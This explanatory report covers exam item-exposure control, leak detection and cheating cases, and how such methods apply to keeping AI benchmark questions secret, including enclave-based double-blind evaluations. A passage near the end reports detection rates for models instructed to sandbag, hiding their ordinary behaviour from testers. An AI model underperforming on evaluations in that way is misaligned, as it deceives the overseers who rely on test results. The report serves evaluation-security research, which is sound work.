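Wim van der Linden and Bernard Veldkamp moved the lottery to before the test. In van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, the computer decides which items each person is eligible to see and leaves the others out of that person's test. It updates each item's probability of eligibility after every taker. As long as the remaining items can always make up a complete test, the rule is

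new probability = old probability × cap / observed exposure rate,

up to a maximum of 1. If everyone has been eligible for an item, 70% have seen it and the cap is 25%, its probability of eligibility drops to 36%. If its exposure rate later falls to 20%, the probability rises again to 45%. The organisation needs no advance simulations and can replace a leaked item without taking the exam offline, because the probabilities adjust themselves. It can also set lower caps for items that are easy to memorise or for places where theft is more likely.

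The same procedure makes sure each test follows the content plan. Before every item, the computer assembles a complete "shadow test" that includes the items already given and satisfies all the content rules, then gives the best unused item from it. If the exclusions make a complete test impossible, the computer lifts them for that person, and later updates make up for the extra exposure.

### What exposure control costs in precision

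Holding back the best items makes scores less precise, but the loss varies widely. Van der Linden and Veldkamp tried their method on a simulated adaptive version of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), with 50-item tests drawn from 753 items, many of them grouped around shared reading passages. Without exposure control, 38 passages and stand-alone items went well over the 25% limit, with an average exposure rate of 70%. With control, nothing exceeded the limit by as much as one percentage point, and the loss of precision was negligible, evidently because the pool had good substitutes for those 38.

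In Han's simulation, however, caps at each ability level sharply increased errors for people more than 1.5 standard deviations from the average, who make up about 13% of takers on a bell curve. The pool had few very easy or very hard items, so once the caps restricted those, the computer had to use poorly matched ones. An organisation that cares most about identifying exceptional candidates would need to write more items at that level before applying such a cap.

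Lengthening the test can restore precision. If the substitutes provide 20% less information, the standard error rises by about 12%, and adding 25% more items reverses that increase. However, a 30-item test would then need 37 or 38 items, which raises the average exposure rate for a pool of 300 items from 10% to about 12.5%.

### How much two people's tests overlap

A person preparing for an exam cares less about any one item than about how much of a friend's test will reappear. Chen and colleagues derived a formula for this overlap, meaning the share of items on one person's test that also appear on another's, averaged over all pairs of takers. For a large number of tests of equal length,

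overlap = (n/k) × S² + k/n,

where S² is the variance of the exposure rates across the pool. The second term is the average exposure rate, which is the lowest possible overlap. The first term is the penalty for uneven use.

If each test draws 30 items from a pool of 300 and every item has an exposure rate of 10%, the variance in exposure rates is zero and two people share an average of three items, or 10% of their test. If half the pool is never used and the other half has exposure rates of 20%, the variance is 0.01 and the average overlap doubles to six items, or 20%, the same as with an evenly used pool of 150 items.

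The formula can also be written as the sum of the squared exposure rates divided by k. This is the average exposure rate of the items people see, so it cannot exceed the highest exposure rate in the pool. Capping each item's exposure rate at 15% therefore guarantees an average overlap of no more than 15%.

Chen and colleagues also report results from a 1998 simulation that compared several methods on 30-item tests drawn from pools of 360 and 720 items.

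| Method | Highest exposure rate, 360 items | Average overlap, 360 items | Average overlap, 720 items | Largest overlap between two tests, 360 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 37.1% | 34.0% | 100% |
| Random choice for early items only | 72.0% | 36.4% | 33.6% | 100% |
| Sympson–Hetter, 10% target | 13.6% | 10.4% | 10.3% | 60% |
| Separate caps by ability level | 10.3% | 8.9% | 5.9% | 33% |
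| Perfectly even use (from the formula) | 8.3% | 8.3% | 4.2% | not simulated |

Without exposure control, doubling the number of items reduced the overlap by only three percentage points, because the computer kept choosing the best ones. Doubling also hardly changed the overlap under the Sympson–Hetter method. A 10% cap on 30-item tests can be met with 300 items, so the computer did not need to use the rest. An organisation that enlarges its pool has to lower the cap as well, or it will pay for items that few people see. *A Comparison of Exposure Control Procedures in CATs Using the 3PL Model* found similar waste. Of the four procedures it compared, only one used almost the whole pool, while the others used about 52% or less of a large one.

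Some pairs of test-takers also share far more questions than average. Under the Sympson–Hetter method, two people shared an average of about three questions in 30, but the pair with the most overlap in the smaller pool shared 18. Two people with nearly the same ability who give similar answers will follow similar paths through the test, whatever the average overlap.

### Bank size, rotation and replacement

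The overlap formula gives a minimum pool size. Chen and colleagues cite a 1998 recommendation that overlap should not exceed 15% for college admissions exams. That limit requires a pool at least 6.7 times as long as the test, or 200 items for a 30-item test. A 10% limit requires 300. Both figures hold only if every item is used equally often, so a real exam needs more items.

Wise and Kingsbury recall a 1977 suggestion that a pool of 100 items could be enough for an adaptive test. By 2000, many adaptive tests had more than 1,000 items, and at least one licensing exam rotated pools of more than 2,000 each. Pools grew partly because content plans require enough items on each topic, and even a large pool can have too few on one. In *Three Practical Issues for Modern Adaptive Testing Item Pools*, Stocking (1994) found the best pool size hard to determine in advance and examined five working pools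 instead.

Organised theft is another reason for a large pool. If each of m people sees a random share r of the pool and remembers all of it, together they collect

1 − (1 − r)^m.

Exposure control protects well against a friend's tip, but only a large pool protects against a team. With an exposure rate of 10%, 20 people would collect 88% of the pool, even if the computer used every item equally often. Kaplan's 70 to 80% is therefore about what you would expect from a small pool and imperfect memories. With 3,000 items and 30-item tests, the exposure rate would be 1%, and the same 20 people would collect only 18% of the pool.

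An organisation could rotate its questions by dividing 3,000 of them into six pools of 500 and using one pool at a time. Twenty thieves would then collect 71% of the current pool, which would greatly help later test takers if the pool stayed in use. If the organisation switched pools before the stolen questions spread, those questions would be almost useless until their pool came back. Wise and Kingsbury consider it unclear whether several pools are safer than one. The main advantage of several pools is that the organisation has a replacement ready when somebody steals the pool in use.

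*Some Considerations in Maintaining Adaptive Test Item Pools* (1988), an ETS report, explains that important characteristics of the pool must stay constant as items are replaced, or scores from different years will not be comparable. Each item removed therefore needs a replacement with a similar topic, difficulty and discrimination. By 2001 ETS had computerised much of this work. *Refining a System for Computerized Adaptive Testing Pool Creation* (Way, Swanson and colleagues, 2001) describes a system that ETS used to build new pools continually for several large exams.

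The number of new items an adaptive exam needs each year depends on how many people take it and how many times the organisation is willing to show each item:

new items per year = takers per year × items per test / showings per item.

Suppose 105,000 people a year take a 30-item test, and the organisation that runs it retires each item after 5,000 showings. It would need 630 new items a year, and in an evenly used pool of 1,000, each item would last about 19 months. At the $1,500 to $2,500 an item quoted earlier for the GMAT, the replacements would cost $9 to $15 per taker, which an exam fee can easily cover. A fixed-form exam that never reuses a form simply needs one new form for each sitting.

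### How organisations detect leaked items

Wise and Kingsbury explain that as more people know a leaked item in advance, its difficulty falls and its discrimination moves towards zero, because weak takers who know the answer do as well as strong ones. The organisation can look for this by comparing the item's actual success rate with the rate it would expect from the same people's answers to other items. A rise in the raw success rate alone could also occur because a stronger group took the exam.

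Suppose 40% of average test takers normally answer an item correctly. If one in ten has learned the answer in advance, the rate rises to 46%. With 1,000 responses, that 6-point rise is almost four times the standard error and hard to miss. If only one in a hundred knows the answer, the rate rises by 0.6 points, and the organisation would need about 27,000 responses for the rise to reach twice the standard error. A small group of cheats can therefore benefit from a leak for a long time without visibly changing the item's statistics. An item can also become easier for innocent reasons, such as schools starting to teach the topic, so a sudden change in one region or after one date is stronger evidence of theft than a gradual drift.

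Computerised exams also record how long each answer takes. Someone who has memorised an item may answer in seconds, so the organisation compares each response time with the time expected given the item and the person's usual speed. It generally compares the logarithms of the times, because a few very slow answers would otherwise distort the results. If a person of average speed takes 12 seconds over an item that usually takes 90, the difference in natural logarithms is about −2. If such differences typically have a standard deviation of 0.5, the answer is about four standard deviations faster than expected.

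A test-taker may have seen questions in advance if they give a run of fast, correct answers to items that have been in use for months but slower, weaker answers to new items. One fast answer proves little, since the person may have guessed or may know the topic very well. Neither explains the pattern well, because guesses are mostly wrong and expertise should also help on new items. A cheat who knows that response times are checked can defeat the check by waiting before answering.

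Organisations also look for people whose answers match too closely, especially their wrong ones. Suppose two people miss the same 20 four-option items and each wrong option is equally tempting. They would choose the same wrong option about seven times by chance, and the chance of 18 or more matches is about one in four million. But 100,000 takers form about five billion pairs, so comparing them all at that threshold would flag more than 1,000 innocent pairs. Some wrong options are also much more tempting than others, which produces even more accidental matches. The method works better when there is already a reason to compare two people, such as having taken the exam at the same test centre.

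Adaptive tests make matching harder still, because two people may have only three items in common. If the organisation finds a stolen answer list online, it can compare people's answers with the list instead. Mistakes in the list are especially useful, because a person who repeats several unusual ones has probably studied it.

The most solid evidence on question exposure may come from cheating cases. From 2003, the website ScoreTop offered previews of live questions from the GMAT, the business school admissions exam, including some that users had posted after taking it. The Los Angeles Times' *Test publisher seeks Web cheaters* reports that access cost $30 a month and that one user claimed to have seen 10 to 12 of the questions word for word on the exam. The GMAT was adaptive and gave people different questions, but ScoreTop had five years to collect them.

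The Graduate Management Admission Council (GMAC), which owns the exam, won a copyright judgment of about $2.3 million in June 2008, and the site closed. About 6,000 scores were in question, and the council cancelled 84 of them (about 1.4%), according to GMAC's *Graduate Management Admission Council Completes Investigation of GMAT Test Takers* (2008). Twelve of those people had posted live questions and lost the right to retake the exam for at least three years. The other 72 had written on the site that they saw its questions on their own exam, and the council allowed them to retake it. All 84 had left written evidence. Cancelling a person's score calls for stronger proof than retiring a question, which statistics can justify on suspicion.

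### Reusing whole forms

The SAT, an American college admissions exam, shows how a shortage of questions can lead an organisation to accept a known risk. For years its owner, the College Board, gave SAT forms in the United States and then reused them overseas. A Reuters investigation, summarised in THE Journal's *College Board Tightens SAT Security But Continues Using Old U.S. Tests Overseas* (2017), found that Asian test-preparation companies were collecting questions from past exams and giving them to clients as practice. When the College Board reused a form, those clients recognised the questions. Because it reused whole forms, one leak could expose every question on a person's exam.

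Education Week (2016) reports that an internal College Board presentation from June 2013 described half of the SATs in inventory as "compromised", meaning that all or part of them had leaked. Reuters identified eight occasions after late 2013 when questions circulated online before the exam took place in Asia. It also found that the College Board had given some overseas exams despite knowing they had leaked.

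The College Board told Reuters in writing that it had weighed the risk of further leaks against the need for enough forms to cover every sitting until January 2016. Its staff had looked for extra forms, taking back some that they had set aside as spares for the PSAT, a related exam, and assembling one more from secure items. Withdrawing the leaked forms would apparently have put the College Board at risk of running out. A larger stock of unused forms would have let it withdraw them.

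In 2016 Reuters obtained hundreds of questions intended for future SAT exams. According to THE Journal's *Massive Breach Exposes Hundreds of Questions for Future SAT Exams* (2016), a College Board lawyer warned that publishing them would destroy their value, and the organisation took the affected forms off its schedule. Limits on exposure could not have prevented this loss, because no test taker had yet seen the questions.

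In 2017 the College Board cut the number of overseas sittings and increased its audits of test centres, but it did not promise to stop reusing American test forms. Another dispute over recycled questions followed the August 2018 exam. More than 2,100 people signed a petition to invalidate all the American scores, and the College Board said its analysis of some scores could take up to six weeks, according to Education Week (2018).

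The Law School Admission Council, which owns the LSAT, required nearly everyone to take the exam at a test centre from August 2026, after a 2025 scandal over services that helped people cheat on the remote test in mainland China (ABA Journal, *LSAT moves to in-person testing in August after China cheating scandal*). About 40% of takers had been working remotely, but they accounted for most of the scores the council withheld for investigation (Tipping the Scales, *Remote LSAT Ending Due to Cheating Concerns*, 2026). FindLaw notes that the council has also reportedly used more of its previously unscored sections to build new exams. Those sections are a reserve of calibrated questions, although the people who trialled them have already seen them.

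## Which exam methods work for AI models, and which do not?

Kaplan needed 20 people to piece together most of the GRE's questions, but a single AI developer can log a whole test word for word when an evaluator runs it through the developer's service. Exams also have thousands of unrelated test takers, while AI evaluators have only a few dozen strong models, many of them closely related. But unlike a person, a saved model can take a new test years later without having learned anything in between.

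### Counting exposure by developer

Exam organisations calculate exposure rates as if each test taker had a separate memory, but models from the same developer share one set of server logs. Suppose an evaluator has a bank of 500 items and gives 50 random ones to one model from each of ten developers. The average exposure rate is 10%, which most exam organisations would accept. But each developer has complete copies of 50 items and could train its next model on them.

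The exposure rate can also overstate the damage. If the evaluator gives the same 50 items to 30 versions of one developer's model, the developer could have recorded all 50 during the first test, so the other 29 tests give it no new items.

A more useful number is the share of the bank that each developer has received. If every test draws a fresh random share r of the bank, a developer has received

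1 − (1 − r)^m

of it after m tests. This is the formula for organised exam theft, with tests in place of thieves. At a tenth of the bank per test and four tests a year, a developer has 34% of the bank after one year and 57% after two. A cap on exposure rates does nothing to slow this down, because random drawing already keeps every item near 10%.

The evaluator could give each developer the same 50 items every time, which would keep that developer's share of the pool at 10%. But the developer might train on those items, so the evaluator would need to add some unseen items to each test and compare scores on the two sets. Using different items for different developers also limits the damage if one leaks its set. Withdrawing a pool for a year, as exam programs do, helps much less, because the developer will still have its copies when the pool returns.

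These precautions work only if the evaluator runs the test. A developer that licenses the whole question set receives every question on the first day. If the model instead runs on computers where the developer cannot record the questions, the developer receives none of them.

### Adaptive and shortened tests

The simplest way to reduce exposure is to show fewer items. A test that uses 50 items from a bank of 500 reveals only a tenth of the bank. Adaptive testing should make such a short test more precise.

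Several groups have tried adaptive testing on language models, mostly by replaying answers the models had already given to a full test. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tracked six models during training. On MMLU, its adaptive method produced steadier and more valid results than random selection did with fifty times as many items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used more than 3,000 models and stopped each test once the ability estimate was precise enough. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) covered six safety tests, including the biology part of WMDP, the public set of proxy questions about weapons.

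| Test | Full size | Adaptive result | Random result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (Bulut) | 500 | 25 items, average error 3.2 points | 25 items, 4.8 points |
| HellaSwag, common sense (Li and colleagues) | 5,600 | 41 items, average error 2.0 points | 100 items, 2.4 points |
| WMDP biology (Spagliardi and colleagues) | 1,273 | 78 items, rank agreement 0.90 | 78 items, 0.86 |
| SafetyBench (Spagliardi and colleagues) | 11,435 | over 3,000 items, rank agreement 0.82 | same number, 0.97 |

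Adaptive selection can greatly shorten a test, but random selection often shortens it nearly as much. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) found in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* that ten adaptive items estimated scores on three safety tests with 18 to 34% less error than ten random ones. By 50 items, random selection was as good or better on five of their eight tests. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) reports a similarly modest advantage in ranking models. With 2% of the full testing budget, its rank correlation implies that about 88% of model pairs are in the right order, against about 81% for random sampling.

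Adaptive selection also uses up the best items first. Suppose 50 of the 500 items have a discrimination of 2, the other 450 have a discrimination of 0.7, and all of them suit the model's ability. A developer that receives the 50 best items then has a tenth of the bank but nearly half of its measuring power. Of the tests that Spagliardi and colleagues examined, WMDP biology had the most uneven discrimination, so a real biology bank could have the same problem.

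Li and colleagues limited the overuse of items by choosing at random among the five most informative. Every item's exposure rate stayed below 12%, and two models' tests overlapped by 11 to 23%. But their models ranged from nearly random guessers to fairly capable systems. The leading developers' models are much closer in ability, so their tests would probably share more items. For a 50-item test, drawing at random within each topic and difficulty level may be better, since it loses little precision and uses the most informative items less often.

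A test that ranks models well can still be too imprecise for a safety decision. If the threshold is 85%, an average error of 3.2 points hardly matters for a model near 60%, but it could easily change the decision for one near 84%. The evaluator can start with a short test and add items only when the result is close to the threshold.

The threshold and the model's score also have to be on the same scale. *Position* (2025) notes that item response theory can give two models with equal accuracy different ability scores, depending on which items they missed. Li and colleagues show two models that each answered 83.3% of a test correctly but had ability scores of 1.2 and 0.6. A developer whose safety policy sets the threshold as a percentage therefore has to convert the ability score into an expected percentage on the full question bank.

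### Too few test takers to calibrate items

Adaptive testing depends on calibrated items, and exams calibrate theirs on large groups of people. Guo and Wang (2005), in *Evaluating Scale Stability of a Computer Adaptive Testing System*, simulated calibration for the GMAT with samples of 1,000 people, drawn from about 169,000 test records. By comparison, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, collected results from 117 representative models released worldwide between 2025 and April 2026. An evaluator with secret items may have permission to test far fewer models.

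In simulations by Takayama and Shimizu (2026, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*), the error in item estimates was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test takers. At that rate, testing 30 models would leave almost six times as much error as testing 1,000 people. Asking one model the same question repeatedly gives a steadier estimate of that model's chance of success, but it does not add a test taker. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding items improved estimates of the models' abilities but hardly improved estimates of the items' properties.

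Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how unreliable such estimates can be. They split their models into two halves of fewer than 100 each and picked the 25 items with the highest estimated discrimination in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of that discrimination on one safety test and 38% on another. Many had seemed to discriminate well only by chance, and an adaptive test would have chosen them first. When the estimation method assumed that extreme values are unlikely, the figures rose to 68% and 76%. Poor calibration may also explain the failure on SafetyBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues had only 19 models to calibrate more than 11,000 items.

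Related models make the sample smaller than it looks. Statisticians approximate the effective number of independent test takers as

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where n is the number of models, m the number in each family and ρ the correlation between responses within a family. Forty models in eight families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, provide about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. Takayama and Shimizu found such family resemblance in real data, where models derived from Mistral had their own pattern of strengths.

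Running one model with different tools and prompts adds few distinct test takers. Bulut compared the effects on ability of language models and their scaffolds, the programs that supply tools, prompts and retries. Where the same models appeared in several scaffolds, the model accounted for 81 to 91% of the variation in ability and the scaffold for 5 to 14%.

Older models are easier to obtain, and an evaluator can run downloadable ones without showing the items to a developer. They are useful for calibrating easy and moderate items, but if every older model misses an item, the evaluator learns only that the item is too hard for them. Li and colleagues calibrated a school science test on 2,998 models from before May 2024 and tried it on 322 later ones. The average error in estimated scores was 4.4 percentage points, compared with 3.2 when they split the models at random. The increase is tolerable,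 but few evaluators will have thousands of older models or such a small gap in ability between older and newer ones.

Human specialists can attempt items that old models always miss, but they are expensive. At $100 an hour, 100 half-hour attempts would cost $5,000 per item, more than twice the price of the finished item in the earlier worked example. Which items are hard also differs between people and models. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reports mostly weak correlations between people's and models' chances of answering school exam items correctly. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but the extent varies widely between subjects and tests.

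The most capable models may be especially poor matches. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) cites earlier work in which models weaker at mathematics reproduced students' results better than stronger ones. That work tested whether models could replace students in trials, but the mismatch is just as much of a problem when specialists replace models. Specialists' results are therefore best used as rough starting estimates, which the evaluator corrects as models answer the items.

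A safety decision may only require judging which group a model belongs to, not a precise ability score. The classification method in Rudner and Guo's *Computer Adaptive Testing for Small Scale Programs and Instructional Institutions* (2011) classified people about as accurately as a popular item response model and remained accurate with calibration samples as small as 100.

The method requires data on how often each group answers each item correctly. In the food-dye example, 80% of technicians and 30% of students succeeded, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that the test taker is a technician by 80/30, or about 2.7. If the odds start even, three correct answers to independent items like this one raise them to about 19 to 1, a 95% probability.

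Even 100 test takers is a lot for an AI evaluator, and the groups are harder to define because nobody has a collection of models known to be able to help build a weapon. An evaluator could use specialists and novices as the two groups, but a model might answer like a specialist on the test without having the specialist's other abilities. The method is more promising for deciding which models need closer study than for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

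### Linking scores by retesting old models

An evaluator that replaces part of a question bank needs to know whether the new items are harder than the old ones. Exam designers check this by repeating some questions, called anchor items, on both forms. If evaluators did the same with AI models, each developer could record the anchor items during the first test and train on them before the second, so the items used to compare the two forms would also be the most exposed.

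Evaluators can instead give the new items to old models. People learn and forget things between exams, but a saved model doesn't change, so any difference between its scores on the two forms comes from the forms and from chance. It can't have memorised the new items, because its training ended before anyone wrote them. Li and colleagues used the same principle to put separately calibrated groups of items on one scale, because every model had answered all of the items.

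Suppose three old models take both forms. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, make the differences easier to compare.

| Old model | Old form | New form | Drop in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 40% | 30% | 0.44 |
| Y | 50% | 39% | 0.45 |
| Z | 60% | 49% | 0.45 |

The new form is harder by about 0.445 in log-odds. A new model then scores 60% on it, which is 0.405 in log-odds. Adding 0.445 gives 0.85, or 70% on the old form. This puts the new model about ten points ahead of Z, which scored 60% on the old form. Without the adjustment, the two would look equal.

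With 100 items on each form, chance variation in the three old models' answers would leave a margin of error of about seven points on that adjustment. Using twelve similar models would halve that margin. The calculation assumes that the new form is harder by the same amount for strong and weak models. If the old models score close to zero on both forms, the evaluator can't tell from their scores which form is harder, so the evaluator has to keep adding recent models to the comparison group.

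Downloadable models suit this purpose best because the evaluator can keep them indefinitely. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, or change how it runs without changing its name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new answers from 16 hosted services, compared them with earlier answers to the same 500 items, and correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct models. An evaluator can run a similar check before trusting a hosted model's scores on new items.

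The GMAT's owner has run a similar check on its scale. According to Guo and Wang, it gave 31 items to new groups of test takers about 20 months after the first trial and found no change beyond random variation. It had to assume that item calibration had kept the earlier and later test takers on the same scale, whereas someone testing an AI model can retest the same model with the same prompts and tools.

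### Detecting leaks and suspicious answers

Some methods for catching exam cheats do not work on AI models. Response time depends on the server's hardware and workload, so a fast answer is poor evidence of memorisation. Shared wrong answers are also poor evidence of cheating, because models that have never seen a leaked answer list still make many of the same mistakes.

Comparing an item's success rate between exposed and unexposed groups is more promising, but the groups must be comparable. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) tried grouping models by whether they were released before or after a public test. Newer models are more likely to have seen the test, but they also differ in other ways. The paper adjusted for ability on other tests and checked whether two ways of averaging the results agreed, then adopted a design that makes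 comparisons within each item.

The owner of a private item bank can make a cleaner comparison by recording which items each developer has received. Suppose a new model scores 80% on 50 items that its developer received earlier and 60% on 50 equally difficult items that it never received. The 20-point gap is a little over twice its standard error, which is good reason to suspect a leak. Detecting a smaller leak would require more items.

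Exam organisations also look for unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy items and passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested this check on models told to act with maximum caution during an evaluation. This is a simple form of sandbagging, in which a model hides its ordinary behaviour from testers. The check flagged 90% of runs when the instruction covered one category of harm and 97% when it applied only after a trigger phrase, but only 35% when it covered every item. It also flagged 10% of normal models. Comparing a model's ability with its earlier result caught 84% of the runs in which the instruction covered every item. A model trained to hide knowledge might be much harder to catch than one following an instruction.

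### Which methods transfer

| Exam method | Does it transfer? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Large item bank | Yes | Each test reveals a smaller share of the bank. |
| Cap on each item's exposure rate | No | One developer can record everything its models receive, so the evaluator has to count exposure by developer. |
| Resting and reusing a pool | Mostly no | A developer's copies remain complete while the pool is out of use. |
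| Adaptive testing | In altered form | It shortens tests but uses up the best items, and random selection often catches up by about 50 items. |
| Trying new items during live tests | In altered form | Live trials show the items to developers, but trials on downloadable models do not. |
| Calibration from test takers' answers | In altered form | The few available models are related, so only cautious estimates or broad difficulty levels are reliable. |
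| Classification into groups | In altered form | It needs fewer test takers than full calibration, but nobody has a known group of dangerous models. |
| Anchor items | Mostly no | Developers can record the anchors and train on them, while old models can link the forms without repeating items. |
| Checks for items that have become easier | In altered form | Records of what each developer received allow a fairer comparison than release dates do. |
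| Response times and matching wrong answers | No | Hardware affects speed, and unrelated models often share mistakes. |
| Checks for unlikely answer patterns | Yes, with limits | They catch selective underperformance much better than uniform underperformance. |

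## How can a model be tested without giving its developer the questions?

Most leading models run only on their developers' servers, so testing one usually means sending every question to those servers. The table lists ways evaluators and developers can limit what happens to the questions after that, from weakest to strongest. Evaluators often combine the first three.

| Arrangement | What the developer receives | Whom the evaluator has to trust |
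|---|---|---|
| Contract that bans training on the test | Questions and responses, which it may store | The developer, to keep its promise and avoid accidents |
| No stored logs | Questions and responses, briefly | The developer, to delete every copy |
| Answer keys and item-level scores withheld | Questions and responses, without the correct answers | The developer, not to work out the answers and train on them |
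| Model runs on the evaluator's machines | Nothing | Only its own staff and suppliers, but the developer has to trust the evaluator with the model |
| Confidential computing | Nothing, if the protections work | The chip makers, the cloud company and the writers of any code it can't inspect |

### Contracts and deleted logs

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the usual way, through OpenAI's own service and under a nondisclosure agreement. Because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the test, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results. Such an agreement protects the developer's secrets, but the evaluator also needs the developer to promise to protect its tests. SecureBio, for example, forbids firms to train on any part of its tests.

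A ban discourages deliberate cheating but does less to prevent accidents, because the engineers who assemble training data may never have read the contract. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and others that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

Under a zero-logging arrangement, the developer's servers process each question and then discard it. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write for Google DeepMind, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that such arrangements and strict contracts have long kept outside test questions confidential. In a technical report, however, Isaac, Messing and their partners warn that both safeguards can fail by accident. Copies may survive in error reports or backups. A developer's misuse monitors might also flag and save a question about a dangerous pathogen. The evaluator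 can't confirm from outside that the developer kept nothing.

### Withholding the answers

SecureBio published its rules for protecting tests around the start of July 2026, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026). When it runs a private test for a developer, it does not share the solutions or other scoring information. It reports only summary statistics, so that the developer can't identify particular questions and train a model to answer them.

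Giving a developer item-level scores would reveal many of the answers. GPT-5.5 got 52% of the 322 virology items right, and under the all-or-nothing scoring rule, a correct response matches the answer key exactly. A list of the items it got right would therefore have given OpenAI complete answers to about 167 of them. Later versions of the model would have gotten different items right, so their scores would have revealed more answers.

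A developer could instead pay experts to answer all 322 questions, which would cost about $64,000 at the $200 per answer that OpenAI reportedly paid for such work. But specialists got fewer than a quarter of these questions right, so most of the purchased answers would be wrong. Withholding the answer key therefore protects the hardest questions best.

These rules apply when SecureBio runs the test. A developer that runs a test itself, as Reflection AI did, may receive the rubrics too.

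### Moving the model instead of the questions

An evaluator can run a downloadable model on its own computers, but to do the same with a proprietary model it would need the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copied them could run the model without paying for it or keeping its safeguards. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, point out that even the size of the weights can be highly sensitive. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a leading model's weights in readable form just to protect a test.

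Confidential computing can avoid this problem by running the model in a secure enclave, an environment whose contents even the computer's operator can't read. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key it creates at startup and destroys at shutdown.

Both parties also need to know what software the enclave is running. As each layer of software loads, the system computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs these fingerprints with a private key that depends on secret numbers inside the chip. In a process called attestation, each party checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. If the source code is public and always produces an identical program, anyone can rebuild it to work out the expected fingerprint.

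Attestation doesn't help if the approved software copies the questions out of the enclave. Each party could check for this by reading the other's code, but the developer's code contains trade secrets and the evaluator's may too. Trask and colleagues propose that each party hide the sensitive parts of its code, and that a separate program check that the hidden parts use only approved operations, such as adding arrays of numbers, which can't send data anywhere.

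### The August 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that two outside evaluators had tested its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model in an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had processed these prompts before, and they covered hazards from chemical and biological weapons to self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore's context.

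The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinates the two sides. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in these steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the evaluator prepares its prompts and evaluation code.
2. One party rents an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
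3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed fingerprints and checks them.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can first upload a mock version for the other to work with.
5. Each party uploads its real material over an encrypted connection.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, with the secret parts hidden, and approves the run.
7. The enclave runs the model on the prompts and sends the results to whichever party the two sides have agreed on.

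The pilot used a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100 graphics chip. AVERI decrypted the model's responses, and its staff graded them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and that neither evaluator could see the weights. In a 2024 trial, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tried the same approach with public material, running the old model GPT-2 on five rows of a biology dataset. The 2026 pilot was the first to protect real secrets on both sides. Trask and colleagues publish no scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence only about the method.

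### Speed and cost

Trask and colleagues put the slowdown from encryption at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not from the pilot. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil sells enclave hosting, report that GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, ran 6.7% slower inside an enclave on eight graphics chips. At that rate, a ten-hour test would take about 40 minutes longer.

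The slowdown rose to about 33% when testers also recorded the model's internal activity. Their recording tool makes the main processor send the graphics chips many more separate instructions, and the enclave has to encrypt all that traffic. Tests that use only written questions don't need the tool.

Trask and colleagues do not say what the pilot cost, but they describe legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, ahead of computing. Both should take less work once the parties have done them a few times. Similar services are appearing elsewhere. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one that tests medical AI on patient data without exposing the data or the model's code.

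Whether an enclave is worth the money depends on how much the questions would cost to replace. Suppose that sending a 100-item test to a developer carries a 10% chance of a leak that ruins every item. Replacing each item costs $2,150 in the earlier worked example, so the expected loss is $21,500. An enclave is then worth using only if it adds less than that to the cost of the test.

### What the evaluators still had to trust

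Enclaves are designed so that a cloud company can't read a customer's data without the chip maker's help. In the pilot, the evaluators wanted to keep their prompts from Google, which owned the model and also ran the cloud. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge requires evaluators to trust Google more. An evaluator could insist on another company's cloud, but Google would then have to put its weights on a competitor's computers.

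AVERI also could not inspect all of Google's code. The partners decided that replacing every proprietary function with an open-source one would take too much engineering, so AVERI accepted that some code would stay outside the list of approved operations. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact program because each build requires private signing keys.

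Mistakes can weaken an enclave even if nobody is dishonest. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), which covers a service that uses similar AMD and NVIDIA technology, advises developers never to trust data that the fingerprints don't cover. Trask and colleagues expect larger models to need clusters of connected enclaves, which would add complexity. The pilot did not test such clusters.

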